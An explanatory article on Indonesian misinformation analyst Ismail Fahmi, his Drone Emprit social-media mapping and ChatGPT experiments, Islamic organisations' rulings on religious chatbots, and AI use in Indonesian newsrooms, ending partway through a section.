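# Ismail Fahmi's views on ChatGPT and generative AI for Indonesian users and media

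## Who is Ismail Fahmi, and what did Fahmi first try with ChatGPT?

Ismail Fahmi is an Indonesian information technology specialist who studies who pushes messages online and how those messages spread. Fahmi founded Drone Emprit, a service that tracks and maps social media conversations. Since late 2022, Fahmi has also spoken publicly about ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and about generative AI in general, meaning software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request.

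Fahmi is also a lecturer in information technology at the Islamic University of Indonesia, according to the speaker notes for *How Artificial Intelligence will influence Indonesia’s 2024 Elections*, a 2023 webinar by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. The notes also list him as founding director of Drone Emprit. He has held a post on the library and information council of Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's two largest Islamic organisations. Fahmi Fadzil, the Malaysian communications minister, is a different person.

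### Buzzers

Much of Fahmi's public work concerns buzzers, the Indonesian term for people, often paid and often running several accounts, who push political or commercial messages on social media. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign interference and Indonesia's buzzer networks* calls them "paid cybertroopers". *Democracy in the Digital Age*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most political buzzers work for agencies. These agencies advertise on Instagram and on shopping sites such as Shopee, and they sell posts, likes, views and made-to-order comments. Buzzers mix political messages with invented personal ones so that their accounts will pass for those of private individuals. They also amplify influencers' posts and start hashtags, which bots (automated accounts) then boost.

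The buzzer trade began with restaurant reviews and product launches. It turned political around the 2012 election for governor of Jakarta, when volunteers for Joko Widodo, later Indonesia's president, flooded social media with messages supporting him. By the 2014 presidential race both sides were hiring agencies, and in the 2017 Jakarta election every candidate had a buzzer team. People usually cite the 2017 campaign as an example of the damage buzzers have done. Buzzers spread manipulated clips of a speech in which the Christian incumbent, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, had referred to verses of the Quran. CSIS counts this among the causes of Basuki's defeat and his later prison sentence for blasphemy.

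Fahmi puts more emphasis on automation than CSIS, which describes a buzzer as a hired person behind a false profile. At an online seminar that a Muhammadiyah policy institute held in September 2021, Fahmi described buzzers as cyber troops who manipulate public opinion through bots, algorithms and automation, according to Tempo's *Drone Emprit Founder Dissects Problems Surrounding 'Buzzers'* (2021). Fahmi added that buzzing had become a profession and that political actors used a great many of these bots. Both descriptions can be true of the same campaign, but Fahmi already thought of the business as largely automated a year before ChatGPT existed.

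### How Drone Emprit maps a conversation

Media Kernels Indonesia, a company Fahmi also founded, runs Drone Emprit (*emprit* is Javanese for a small finch). At its simplest, the service counts online conversations. In October 2026, for example, Fadhliansyah (2026), in *Drone Emprit Ungkap Respons Publik Usai Putusan MK Soal Gibran*, reported its analysis of 93,411 conversations after a Constitutional Court ruling concerning the vice president, Gibran Rakabuming Raka. The analysis also sorted the conversations by sentiment (whether the writer seems to be for or against something) and found that sentiment favourable to the lawsuit predominated.

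Counts of this kind are easy to inflate, and buzzers exist to inflate them. Ten thousand posts may come from ten thousand annoyed citizens or from a few hundred accounts run in shifts. To tell these apart, analysts usually use social network analysis, which maps how accounts relate to one another. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts when one reposts, answers or mentions the other. Accounts that keep repeating each other appear close together on the map, while those with little contact appear far apart, so a quarrel between two political camps tends to show up as two dense clusters with few lines between them.

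The map can also yield a number for each account. One common measure, betweenness, captures how far an account serves as a bridge. Take every pair of other accounts, *s* and *t*, find the shortest chains of links that join them, and ask what share of those chains runs through the account in question, *v*. The score is the sum of these shares over all pairs:

betweenness(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*,*t* | *v*) / σ(*s*,*t*)

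Here σ(*s*,*t*) is the number of shortest chains between *s* and *t*, and σ(*s*,*t* | *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. Suppose there are two groups of five people. The people in each group talk only among themselves, except that all ten also exchange messages with one outsider. There are 25 pairs with one person from each group, and the only shortest chain between the two people in each pair goes through the outsider, who scores 25. Everyone else scores zero. The outsider can hold this position without having many followers or posting often.

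Before the 2019 presidential election, Fahmi's company, Media Kernels, applied network analysis to buzzers. The hashtag #SkandalSandiaga ("Sandiaga scandal") was spreading on Twitter against Sandiaga Uno, a vice-presidential candidate. CSIS credits Media Kernels with identifying the network of bots and buzzers behind the hashtag's rise.

A map like this is decent evidence of who spread a message and in what order, but much weaker evidence of who commissioned it, because a repost doesn't show whether anyone was paid. Even data released by the platform may not settle the matter. The Lowy Institute article discusses new data from X (formerly Twitter) that revealed networks amplifying false narratives, yet it still describes attribution as "frustratingly elusive".

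### Clients and targets

Drone Emprit is a business as well as a public reference point, and this has raised a question about its independence. *Ketika Penyebaran Berita Palsu Melahirkan Industri Baru* ("When the Spread of Fake News Gives Birth to a New Industry"), an academic case study by Legowo, uses Drone Emprit as its example of that industry. According to Legowo, such firms sell the ability to analyse with AI how false news spreads. The organisations most likely to want this analysis are often ones whose own campaigns might warrant the same scrutiny.

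Werdmuller (2021), in *How one coder became Indonesia’s misinformation guru*, quotes the central passage of a 2021 profile of Fahmi in the technology magazine *Rest of World*, which refers to "entities who could be either his clients or his targets". According to the profile, the overwhelming majority of observers thought Fahmi managed this overlap successfully and had built real credibility as an authority on misinformation.

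The profile supports the claim that most observers trust Drone Emprit, which is separate from the claim that it is independent. Its reputation still matters, because a monitoring firm that shielded its customers would risk losing the credibility it sells. Other analysts can also repeat a network map if they can get the same posts. But the judgements behind a map are harder to check from outside, including which keywords and dates to use, which clusters of accounts to label as buzzers, and which disputes to map at all. A conflict of interest could influence the choice of disputes even if every map were accurate. None of this is evidence that Fahmi has favoured a client.

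### What ChatGPT does with a request

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write answers. The instruction or question that a user types in is the prompt. The program first cuts the prompt into small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. It then works out a probability for every piece that could come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. A whole paragraph comes about in this way, one piece at a time. Written out, the probability of an answer is a product:

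P(answer | prompt) = P(first piece | prompt) × P(second piece | prompt, first piece) × …

The probabilities come from training. The developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. Further training, partly on people's ratings of sample answers, makes the model follow instructions and refuse some of them.

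This procedure does not require looking anything up. Unlike many later chatbots, the ChatGPT of December 2022 could not search the web, and its training text stopped in 2021. When the Indonesian scholar Ahmad Najib Burhani tried it that winter, one of the replies he got was that it could not answer because it had no access to the internet or to recent events. Chatbots' descriptions of themselves are not always reliable, but this one was correct, and the limitation matters for interpreting Fahmi's experiment.

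### The criminal code request

On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Indonesian House of Representatives (the DPR) passed a new criminal code. VOI's *Polemics Of The Criminal Code Law On Social Media* cites the monitoring service Netray, which found that negative sentiment dominated the Twitter conversation. It also quotes the activist Dandhy Laksono, who listed a series of controversial laws and suggested that the public should perhaps press for change in the political system rather than in individual bills.

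Fahmi asked ChatGPT to write the complaint and posted the exchange on Twitter. Burhani, a research professor at Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency, described the exchange in a column for the newspaper *Kompas* in January 2023. Fahmi called the code newly ratified in his prompt, so the prompt must date from between 6 December and the column's appearance. He told ChatGPT that the new code could convict people considered to have insulted members of the DPR, then asked for a sarcastic expression of resentment at those members for passing the law.

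ChatGPT returned several paragraphs, which Burhani found funny. It thanked the members of parliament for protecting freedom of opinion by restricting it. It wrote that everyone knows "members of the DPR are perfect creatures that are never wrong", and that they have committed no errors or crimes, so of course nobody should be able to insult them.

This is competent sarcasm. The first joke is praise that contradicts itself within the sentence. The second is more structured. It supplies the premise that would make a ban on insults fair (perfect legislators), then draws the conclusion deadpan. A program that only strung together angry words about parliament would not have produced that. The reply stayed on its subject and target, and sustained the irony for more than one sentence.

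The exchange is less clear evidence of how well ChatGPT writes Indonesian. Burhani's column gives both prompt and reply in English, and the stiffness of the prompt ("Make an expression of resentment") suggests a translation. If the exchange was in Indonesian, as seems likely, the irony still came through in translation, which is some evidence that ChatGPT has a command of the language. But translation loses details that would show a finer feel for Indonesian, such as the level of formality or a phrase borrowed from the country's politicians. Burhani did remark that AI writing in general was coherent and grammatically correct, in Indonesian as well as English.

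The experiment also tested less than it might seem to. ChatGPT's training data could not have included a law passed that month, so everything specific in its answer had to come from Fahmi's prompt, including any imprecision. The prompt spoke of insulting members of the DPR, whereas the relevant provisions, Articles 240 and 241, concern insults to the government and state institutions. ChatGPT based its joke on the prompt's premise without correcting it. It also did not have to recognise irony, because Fahmi had explicitly asked for it. People post the answers that made them laugh, so one good reply, quoted in part, does not show how often the same prompt would produce a flat one.

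The reply's words are all thanks and compliments, so a program that judges sentiment by vocabulary could easily classify it as support for parliament. Such programs are known to handle sarcasm poorly. *Examining online discussions, influential actors, and sentiments of ChatGPT adoption* (Putra, 2024), a master's thesis on Indonesian posts about ChatGPT, discusses satirical expression as one of the difficulties of sentiment analysis. A tool that writes sarcasm on request therefore makes opinion a little harder to measure, which is a complication for someone in Fahmi's line of work. Burhani reports the prompt and the joke but no conclusion that Fahmi drew from them, so it is unclear whether Fahmi had this in mind.

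The distinction the joke plays with, between criticism and insult, is still in dispute. In April 2026 the Constitutional Court heard a challenge to the criminal code. The legislator Rudianto Lallo defended Articles 240 and 241 on the House's behalf, according to *House Talks Criticism vs Insult Against Govt, State Institutions* (2026), from the court's news service. He argued that the articles serve to distinguish constructive criticism from insult, and that criminal punishment is a last resort. It is not clear whether a paragraph of poisonous compliments would count as criticism or insult.

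### Other experiments

Trying ChatGPT and showing people the results was popular in Indonesia. Putra collected posts on X from the day ChatGPT launched to 31 January 2024 and found 9,371 about adopting it, 1,637 about its risks and 950 about trust in it. The posts about adoption were mostly positive, and their most relevant topic was exploring and experimenting with ChatGPT's answers. Putra's network map shows Fahmi's account as one of those that bridged different groups of users. The most influential accounts in the adoption discussion were automated ones such as @collegemenfess, which publish anonymous messages from students.

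A bridging position is evidence that Fahmi was part of the discussion but not of what Fahmi wrote, and an account can owe some of its place on such a map to other people mentioning it. Searches found no experiment by Fahmi other than connecting ChatGPT to Drone Emprit, either from those first months or with newer tools in 2025 and 2026. There may well be others, since old posts on X, Facebook and YouTube are hard to search. Burhani mentions one more early exchange on Twitter, in which Fahmi and Ulil Abshar Abdalla were among those discussing "KyAI", a pun on AI and *kyai*, the word for a religious teacher.

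## How far should Indonesians trust a chatbot's answers?

Fahmi and the cleric Ulil Abshar Abdalla discussed the pun "KyAI" on Twitter. The pun describes a chatbot as the religious teacher people ask about anything from prayer to debt. Burhani does not report what either thought of the idea, but he took it seriously himself. He wrote that AI could begin to move expertise from people to machines, and observed that ChatGPT already gave balanced answers on religious questions such as smoking.

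Even a balanced answer can be a problem. Indonesia's two largest Islamic organisations disagree about smoking, for example. Muhammadiyah's scholars ruled in 2010 that it is haram (forbidden), while those of Nahdlatul Ulama (NU) have mostly classed it as disliked but allowed. An accurate answer that sets out both views still leaves a Muhammadiyah member to work out which one to follow. Both organisations publish their rulings, so people can check a chatbot's answers against them. That is partly why religion is the best documented case of Fahmi's concern about what users learn from chatbots.

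### Fahmi's appeal to Muhammadiyah

According to *Dakwah di Era Artificial Intelligence* (Marwantika, 2023), Fahmi urged Muhammadiyah to pay attention to using and developing AI for da'wah (Islamic preaching and outreach), because many boarding-school students and religious teachers were already going to ChatGPT and similar tools for information about Islam. The paper cites Erdy Nasrul's February 2023 article in the newspaper Republika, which ran under a headline saying that Muhammadiyah must use AI to strengthen da'wah.

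Marwantika cautions that statements by individual figures are not official positions. But the later *Da'wah in the Algorithmic Era* (Marwantika and Dauda, 2025) cites the same Republika article for a stance taken by Muhammadiyah itself. It adds that students and teachers rely on ChatGPT to prepare sermons. The earlier account is safer, so the appeal is best read as Fahmi's own view.

The summary gives Fahmi's starting point and his conclusion, but not much in between. The argument that connects them probably runs like this:

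1. A student with a question asks ChatGPT before asking a teacher, or the teacher asks ChatGPT before answering the student.
2. ChatGPT builds its answer from patterns in the text it learned from, so a teaching that is rare in that text has little effect on the answer.
3. Muhammadiyah's teaching then reaches fewer people, even though nobody has argued against it.
4. Muhammadiyah therefore has to get its teaching into the tools people use, or build a tool of its own.

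Marwantika also cites an interview in which Etin Anwar, a deputy leader of NU's branch for the United States and Canada, said NU should supply correct information so that AI would not be biased on Islamic subjects.

The first step is plausible, but "many" is based on observation, not a count. Fahmi's inclusion of teachers matters because a preacher who gets a wrong answer may repeat it to a whole mosque, misleading more people than a student would. Republika reported that by July 2026 the ministry of religious affairs was describing "AI ustaz" (chatbot preachers) as popular with young people.

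There is also slight evidence of the habit among scholars. *Penggunaan Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Pendidikan dan Dakwah* (Izzah, Aziz and Fathurohman, 2025) studies how Muhammadiyah's principles apply to AI. Its bibliography links to the decisions of Muhammadiyah's 2022 congress, and the link ends in a tag naming ChatGPT as the referrer, which suggests that somebody found the document by asking the chatbot. If so, ChatGPT led a reader to Muhammadiyah's own text, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument.

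### One question in two languages

The second step is harder to test from outside because users cannot see the training text. Burhani came close to testing it by asking ChatGPT whether Ahmadiyah is heretical, once in English and once in Indonesian. The movement began in British India in the nineteenth century. Most of its members regard its founder as a prophet, and many other Muslims consider this belief incompatible with Islam.

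In English, ChatGPT declined to judge Ahmadiyah, writing that belief is a personal matter and that everyone is free to hold their own beliefs. In Indonesian, it wrote that some Muslim countries consider Ahmadiyah heretical and forbid its activities, then added that this view was very controversial and not accepted by everyone.

The two answers are compatible, but they would leave readers with different impressions. The English reader gets a principle of religious freedom, while the Indonesian reader gets a report of bans with a qualification. Marwantika lists consistency among AI's advantages over human authorities, who interpret texts differently and become emotionally involved, but Burhani's result counts against AI being consistent.

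Burhani concluded that AI has a kind of "ideology", which comes from its designers or from the data. Which source it is matters a good deal for Fahmi's argument. Publishing more Muhammadiyah material could shift the answers if the Indonesian answer differed because Indonesian writing about Ahmadiyah differs. But if the difference came from later training on people's ratings, more text might change very little, and Muhammadiyah would need its own tool.

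One pair of answers can't settle this or even rule out chance, since ChatGPT may answer the same question differently an hour later. Asking the question twenty times in each language would have shown whether the gap was stable. Burhani also used a very early version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

His follow-up question may be more telling. He asked what NU thought of Ahmadiyah, and ChatGPT replied that it had no information because it lacked internet access. That explains little, because Indonesian organisations had been arguing about Ahmadiyah for decades before the training text ended. Either NU's position was too rare in that text for ChatGPT to reproduce it, or the program was being cautious with a sensitive subject. Either way, the user got no answer to a question about one of the largest Islamic organisations in the world. ChatGPT did at least admit that it had no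 information, which a later version often failed to do.

### Fourteen rulings on yoga

Early tests were discouraging. *Evaluating AI-Generated Fatwas* (Billah et al., 2023) compared answers from ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard with official fatwas (qualified scholars' opinions on points of Islamic law) from NU and Muhammadiyah. It concluded that neither program could reason like a *mufti*, a scholar who issues fatwas.

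*Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jana, 2026) describes a more recent and more specific test. In June 2025, Jana asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to report fourteen published fatwas on yoga from scholars and institutions around the world. The questions were plain, such as what a named scholar says about yoga in Islam, and Jana asked no follow-ups. An answer counted as correct if its conclusion matched the fatwa's, even if the reasoning was poor. ChatGPT got six right and eight wrong, and all eight wrong answers made the ruling more permissive than it was.

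In the Indonesian result, ChatGPT correctly reported the three-part ruling on yoga by the Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI), the country's main fatwa-issuing body. MUI forbids yoga with Hindu rituals, forbids yoga with meditation and mantras, and allows yoga as purely physical exercise.

Several of the errors were serious. ChatGPT reported that two institutions, in Pakistan and South Africa, had issued no fatwa on yoga, then guessed that they would probably allow it. Both had published rulings against it. For an institute in Zambia, it cited an unrelated fatwa about a cupping treatment. It also linked to a video in which the preacher Assim al-Hakeem forbids yoga, but reported the opposite conclusion.

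This last case is evidence against the idea that supplying the right text solves the problem, because ChatGPT could search the web by then and had found the right source. ChatGPT can also be wrong about widely read texts. It stated that Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid had not addressed yoga by name, although his fatwa against all forms of yoga had more than 345,000 views.

Three of the errors Jana counted are debatable. According to Jana's own summaries, the Egyptian, Malaysian and Qatari rulings leave some room for physical exercise without the religious elements, which is roughly what ChatGPT reported. Excluding those three leaves five clear errors in fourteen, still far too many for someone who means to act on the answer. Jana also asked everything in one session to limit carry-over between questions. If this means a single conversation, it could have increased carry-over, because ChatGPT uses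 its earlier answers as context for later ones. The permissive Malaysian answer came straight after the correct one about MUI and followed the same logic.

Jana limits the findings to GPT-4o, and newer models may do much better. The questions quoted are in English, so the test doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered questions asked in Indonesian. It does support opening the source a chatbot links to before relying on what the chatbot says about it.

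### Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling

NU set a stricter rule in September 2023, seven months after Fahmi's appeal. At a national conference of its scholars in Jakarta, a committee on current questions decided that Muslims may ask AI about religion but may not act on its answers. The committee's chair, Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, announced the decision at a press conference, according to the state news agency ANTARA.

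NU forbids people from acting on a chatbot's religious answer without confirming it with a teacher, even if the answer is right. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to shorten prayers on a journey, confirms the answer with a teacher and then prays that way has followed the teacher, so they haven't broken the rule.

Hasan argued that AI may come to know more than people do, but that nobody can yet guarantee its answers are true. He added that non-Muslims still produce most of this technology, and that this biases the answers. *From Isnad to Algorithm* (Saifulloh and Samsuriyanto, 2026) lists hallucination, in which the program makes things up in fluent prose, as a further reason for caution. The yoga test supports the concerns about accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the makers' religion biases the answers, because a lean towards permissive answers could equally come from the kind of writing common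 online.

*AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, an opinion piece also published by ANTARA, defends the ruling on different grounds, arguing that learning religion from Google or AI without a teacher makes young people radical. It cites a survey of 947 secondary-school students, of whom 83.3% thought Indonesia's state ideology, Pancasila, could be replaced. But the survey is poor evidence that chatbots radicalise anyone. It took place between January and March 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the figures quoted do not compare students who used AI with students who didn't. In the same survey, 99.3% of students accepted differences of belief.

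Some of NU's reasons could stop applying. Hasan explicitly limited his point about accuracy to the present, and an AI built by Muslims would address the point about bias. Another objection would remain however much the technology improved. Islamic scholarship traditionally rests on *sanad*, a chain of teachers through whom knowledge has been passed down, and each scholar is morally responsible for the opinions he gives. Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry of religious affairs objected that AI has no teacher, no sanad and no moral responsibility. *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) reports that MUI also warned the following month against learning religion from AI without a teacher. The head of MUI's da'wah commission had encouraged Muslims to use AI in 2021, but the two positions are compatible if AI introduces a subject and a teacher has the last word. In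 Republika's *Ramai Dakwah Buatan AI di Medsos, Ini Respons Ketua RMI NU* (2026), the chair of NU's association of boarding schools took roughly that position on AI-made sermons, calling them only a first introduction.

Fahmi and NU disagreed less than the word "haram" suggests. Adeni's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Source of Islamic Information* describes NU as more closed than Muhammadiyah, but also quotes NU's recommendation that its central board create an AI with a database from NU. Fahmi had likewise wanted Muhammadiyah to develop AI. They disagreed mostly about what users should do in the meantime. In Marwantika's summary, Fahmi's appeal starts from what people already do and sets no limit on following a chatbot's answers.

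### Muhammadiyah's guidance and its own chatbot

Muhammadiyah has tended to give advice on AI, whereas NU gave a ruling. Adeni quotes an October 2023 article on Muhammadiyah's website that tells readers to use AI as a tutor and not as a "jockey", Indonesian slang for someone who sits an exam for someone else. A second article, from January 2024, concedes that AI is taking over part of the authority of religious scholars and urges Muhammadiyah's preachers to master the technology rather than give up. According to Saifulloh and Samsuriyanto, Muhammadiyah's preaching council in Semarang calls AI "imitation intelligence" and invokes the Quranic command to verify a report before believing it.

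Izzah and colleagues turn such principles into something closer to a rule. They conclude that AI is generally permitted as a means, and that its status depends on how it is used. It can become recommended when it widens access to religious knowledge, and disliked or forbidden when it misinforms people about religion, enables plagiarism, erodes critical thinking or violates privacy. On this view, unlike NU's, following a correct answer from a chatbot isn't wrong in itself. As of December 2025, they were also calling for supervision by qualified scholars and for an official Muhammadiyah guideline.

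By then a Muhammadiyah preacher named Kasmui had built ChatMu GPT, which runs on OpenAI's technology but bases its answers on Muhammadiyah texts. In March and April 2025, Marwantika and Dauda compared it with MuslimAI.ai, an international chatbot billed as a spiritual companion. They asked each chatbot six questions, including whether a woman may lead other women in prayer at an office or on a campus. Both said yes. ChatMu cited Muhammadiyah's manual of worship and specified that the leader should stand in the middle of the first row, while MuslimAI offered encouragement but cited no source.

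The comparison doesn't include ChatMu's actual answer to the question about greeting non-Muslims on their holidays. The paper infers from ChatMu's other replies what it "would likely" answer, and later treats this inference as a finding. The answers to the other five questions still suggest that the texts behind a chatbot shape what it says, which Fahmi's argument depends on. They also show a drawback, since ChatMu left little room for the views of NU or anyone else.

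In November 2026 Muhammadiyah introduced an official chatbot, ChatHPT, which answers questions about Islam by referring to the organisation's own documents (Sumiyati, *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT*, 2026). HPT usually stands for the collected rulings of Muhammadiyah's scholars. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) lists worship, everyday matters and fatwas among the chatbot's subjects. Fahmi had urged Muhammadiyah to develop this kind of tool, but that doesn't show that his appeal led to ChatHPT.

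Systems like this usually search a collection for passages that match the question, add them to the prompt and have a language model write the answer. This gives the model text it might otherwise lack, but it can still misread a passage, as GPT-4o did with Assim al-Hakeem's video. A Muhammadiyah member who wants Muhammadiyah's ruling has good reason to start with ChatHPT and then read the ruling itself. Someone who wants to know what Islam teaches about smoking may need to ask elsewhere as well.

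## How does Fahmi use ChatGPT to analyse social media, and what could such tools change in journalism?

Fahmi's slides for a workshop on 23 April 2024 describe how to connect ChatGPT to Drone Emprit and ask it questions about a conversation on Twitter (X). ChatGPT works from the tweets, much as ChatHPT draws on Muhammadiyah's documents.

As in Drone Emprit's other work, a program called a crawler first collects posts on a subject automatically, and the system counts them. The system then selects the top 200 tweets and sends them to ChatGPT with a prompt. It does this through an API, which lets one program send data to another, so nobody has to paste the tweets into a chat window. A human analyst then works with ChatGPT's response.

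Fahmi meant this to ease four problems: volume, speed, expertise and depth. At ten seconds a post, a person would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, to read 100,000 posts. An analyst who reads network maps well may know little about the law or policy people are arguing over. Counts show how many people are angry, but not why.

ChatGPT helps with some of these more than others. The same person could read 200 tweets in a little over half an hour, so selecting the tweets is mostly what reduces the volume. ChatGPT adds a quick written answer to several questions at once and some background knowledge, which are still useful to a service that follows many subjects a day.

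The most likely reasons for a limit are length and cost. If a tweet is about 80 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, then 200 tweets are 16,000 tokens and 100,000 tweets are eight million. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, accepted 128,000 tokens at once, or about 1,600 tweets, so 200 was a cautious choice. A larger system could send the posts in batches, have the model label each one and then count the labels.

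### The election ruling

The live example in Fahmi's slides was about a court ruling from the previous day. On 22 April 2024, the Constitutional Court rejected petitions from the two losing tickets in that year's presidential election, who wanted a new vote without the winners, Prabowo Subianto and Gibran Rakabuming Raka. Three of the eight judges dissented. Fahmi asked ChatGPT five questions about the reaction on Twitter, including what arguments people made for and against the ruling and whether there were any signs of mobilisation or unrest.

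With the criminal code in 2022, ChatGPT had only Fahmi's short description to work from, whereas here it had 200 people's reactions. This is an improvement, but tweets about a ruling are a poor source on the ruling itself. If a popular tweet misstates what the judges decided, ChatGPT should report the mistake as something people believe, but it could easily repeat it as fact, especially if the prompt doesn't ask it to distinguish what people believe from what the judges decided.

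The questions also differ in difficulty. People repeat the main arguments about a ruling thousands of times, so 200 tweets will probably contain most of them. Signs of unrest may be rare, local and early. One post that gives the time and place of a rally can matter more than a thousand that call the judges cowards, and a small selection could easily miss it.

### What 200 posts can miss

The slides don't define "top". It could mean the most reposted tweets, the most viewed, or those from accounts with the most followers. Ranking by reposts is common, and an invented example shows its possible effect.

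Suppose there are 100,000 original posts about a ruling. A campaign that supports the ruling has written 150 of them, and its 300 accounts repost each of those posts. Another 200 posts call for a rally, but each gets about ten reposts. Fifty posts by unconnected people get more than 300 reposts each, and all the other posts get fewer than 300.

| Kind of post (invented figures) | Number among 100,000 | Number in the top 200 by reposts | Average number in a random 200 |
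|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared, no campaign | 50 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Campaign for the ruling | 150 | 150 | 0.3 |
| Calls for a rally | 200 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 99,600 | 0 | 199.2 |

The campaign wrote 0.15% of the posts but 75% of the 200 selected. ChatGPT could summarise those 200 perfectly and still report that support for the ruling dominates. It would also find no call for a rally, because none of the selected posts contains one.

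Ranking posts by reposts favours organised accounts because reposting takes little effort and a group can agree to repost the same few posts. Ordinary users spread their reposts over thousands. Three hundred accounts are a tiny part of a national conversation, but here they are enough to fill most of the places in the ranking.

A random selection would fix part of this. With 200 random posts, an estimate of how opinion divides would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure, which is good enough for many purposes. It would do much less for the rally. Each random post has a 0.2% chance of being one of the calls, so the chance of missing all of them is

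(1 − 0.002)^200 ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. It would take roughly 1,500 random posts to have a 95% chance of catching even one. Searching all 100,000 posts for words such as "rally" and for place names would be cheaper and more reliable, and ChatGPT could then read the matches.

Reading the top 200 posts still makes sense if the question is what most users saw, because those posts were widely shared, whoever pushed them. Drone Emprit also has an unusual advantage, since its network map should show the campaign's 300 accounts as one cluster. An analyst could take 50 posts from each cluster, or at least tell ChatGPT which cluster each post came from. The workflow in the slides does neither, and sends ChatGPT only the top tweets and a prompt.

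### Checking the answers

The slides report no measurement of accuracy. A basic test would be cheap. Two analysts read the same 200 tweets without seeing ChatGPT's answer and agree on a list of the arguments in them. They then work out two figures:

precision = arguments ChatGPT listed that really are in the tweets / all the arguments it listed

recall = arguments in the tweets that ChatGPT listed / all the arguments in the tweets

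If the analysts find ten arguments and ChatGPT lists eight, six of which match theirs, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Low precision means that ChatGPT invents or misreads arguments, perhaps by taking sarcastic praise of the judges for support, and low recall means that it misses them. Neither figure tests the selection, so the analysts would also have to ask the same questions about a random sample of 200 and compare the answers.

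The human analyst is the main protection against these errors, but an analyst who reads only the response may notice an absurd claim and can't notice an omission. Requiring ChatGPT to give a tweet's number for every argument it reports would help. The question about unrest needs particular care, because a model asked for signs of trouble may present ordinary anger as a sign of unrest. The prompt should make clear that "none" is an acceptable answer.

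Fahmi proposed three safeguards: transparency, anonymised data and access controls. Anonymising makes sense when the tweets go to an American company, and the law is another reason for care. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) dan Organisasi Berita di Indonesia*, Manan (2024) reminds news organisations that unlawfully disclosing other people's personal data can lead to up to four years in prison under Indonesia's 2022 data protection law. But without account names, ChatGPT can't distinguish forty similar tweets by forty people from forty by one person, and anyone can often find the author of a public tweet by searching for its text. Replacing each name with a code would solve the first problem but not the second.

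Searches found no description of a later version of the system from 2025 or 2026. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so a current version may well read more than 200 posts.

### Newsrooms that already work this way

Searches also found no direct remark by Fahmi on how ChatGPT would affect journalists or newsrooms. But his workflow resembles that of many newsrooms, where software now picks out what people are talking about, a language model writes something from it and an editor checks the result. Those newsrooms' experience is therefore the best available evidence of what tools like his could change.

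Manan wrote the briefing paper for the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI), an Indonesian journalists' organisation, which held discussions with newsrooms in September 2024. Journalists' most common use of AI was looking for background information, followed by finding story ideas, editing and analysing data. IDN Times also has a robot reporter, Timmy, that produces eight kinds of article, from earthquake warnings and match results to explanations of song lyrics. In 2023 the broadcaster tvOne introduced virtual presenters.

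The most instructive case is Zona Utara, a smaller outlet that used AI to pull records of about 5,000 legislative candidates from the election commission's data for a site called *Tagih Janji* ("Call in the Promises"). Like Fahmi's work, this used software to go through more material than a small staff could read. Zona Utara also tried having AI write entire articles, and reached twelve a day without an editor. It then ended the trial and now sends every AI-written article to an editor, though Manan doesn't say why.

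AJI's later handbook, *Kecerdasan Artifisial dalam Arus Informasi dan Media* (Masduki, Adzkia and Marsiela, 2025), also recommends that newsrooms use AI as an aid under close human supervision and be open with readers about it. Masduki teaches journalism at the Islamic University of Indonesia, where Fahmi also lectures. The handbook repeats a 2023 assessment that generative AI was unsuited to breaking news, partly because many models' training data stopped at a fixed date. Web search has since weakened that argument, and Fahmi's method avoids the cutoff problem by supplying the day's tweets. Journalists still need to check the facts, since those tweets may be wrong.

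### Speed and story choice at Liputan6.com

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Transforming News Production at Liputan6.com* (Rosadi, Fadilah and Puspitasari, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It describes Liputan6 AI, the in-house system of one of Indonesia's most visited news sites. The system can take an article from Liputan6.com or another outlet in the same group and rewrite it from a different angle within ten minutes. It also makes infographics from data that editors enter.

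A dashboard shows editors which topics are rising on Google over periods ranging from the last 20 minutes to the last 24 hours. Its weakness, like that of a top-200 list, is that it shows what is already popular. Buzzers can't raise search figures just by reposting, but a hashtag they promote may lead people to search for it on Google. The editors told Rosadi and colleagues that journalists still decide what to cover by instinct. Manan, however, describes newsrooms abroad where editors who use social media monitoring increasingly ask reporters for stories likely to draw traffic, at the expense of stories that matter to the public.

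According to a product manager at the parent company, AI can cut costs, time and staffing by up to 50%. This estimate comes from someone who helps design the system, and "up to 50%" could mean much smaller savings. The study also credits AI with helping to raise traffic, but its figures show only that 55% of visits go to timeless articles and 45% to trending ones. It gives no figures from before AI was introduced, which would be needed to show an increase.

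The site's rules forbid using AI to publish automatically or to establish facts without verification. They refer to a 2025 regulation on AI from the Press Council, which oversees Indonesian journalism. Rosadi and colleagues conclude that AI assists journalists and does not replace them. They interviewed only the editor-in-chief, the managing editor and the product manager, so this conclusion reflects management's view of the system. Reporters might describe it differently, particularly if they had heard the staffing estimate.

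### A prefix that changes the blame

The errors an editor has to catch can be very small. Pulitzer Center's *Journalism in the Age of Prompts* (2025), an analysis by Indonesian journalists, describes how they asked ChatGPT in Indonesian on 30 August 2025 who Affan Kurniawan was. Affan, a motorcycle taxi driver, had died two days earlier when a police armoured vehicle ran him over during a protest in Jakarta, and his death set off very large demonstrations.

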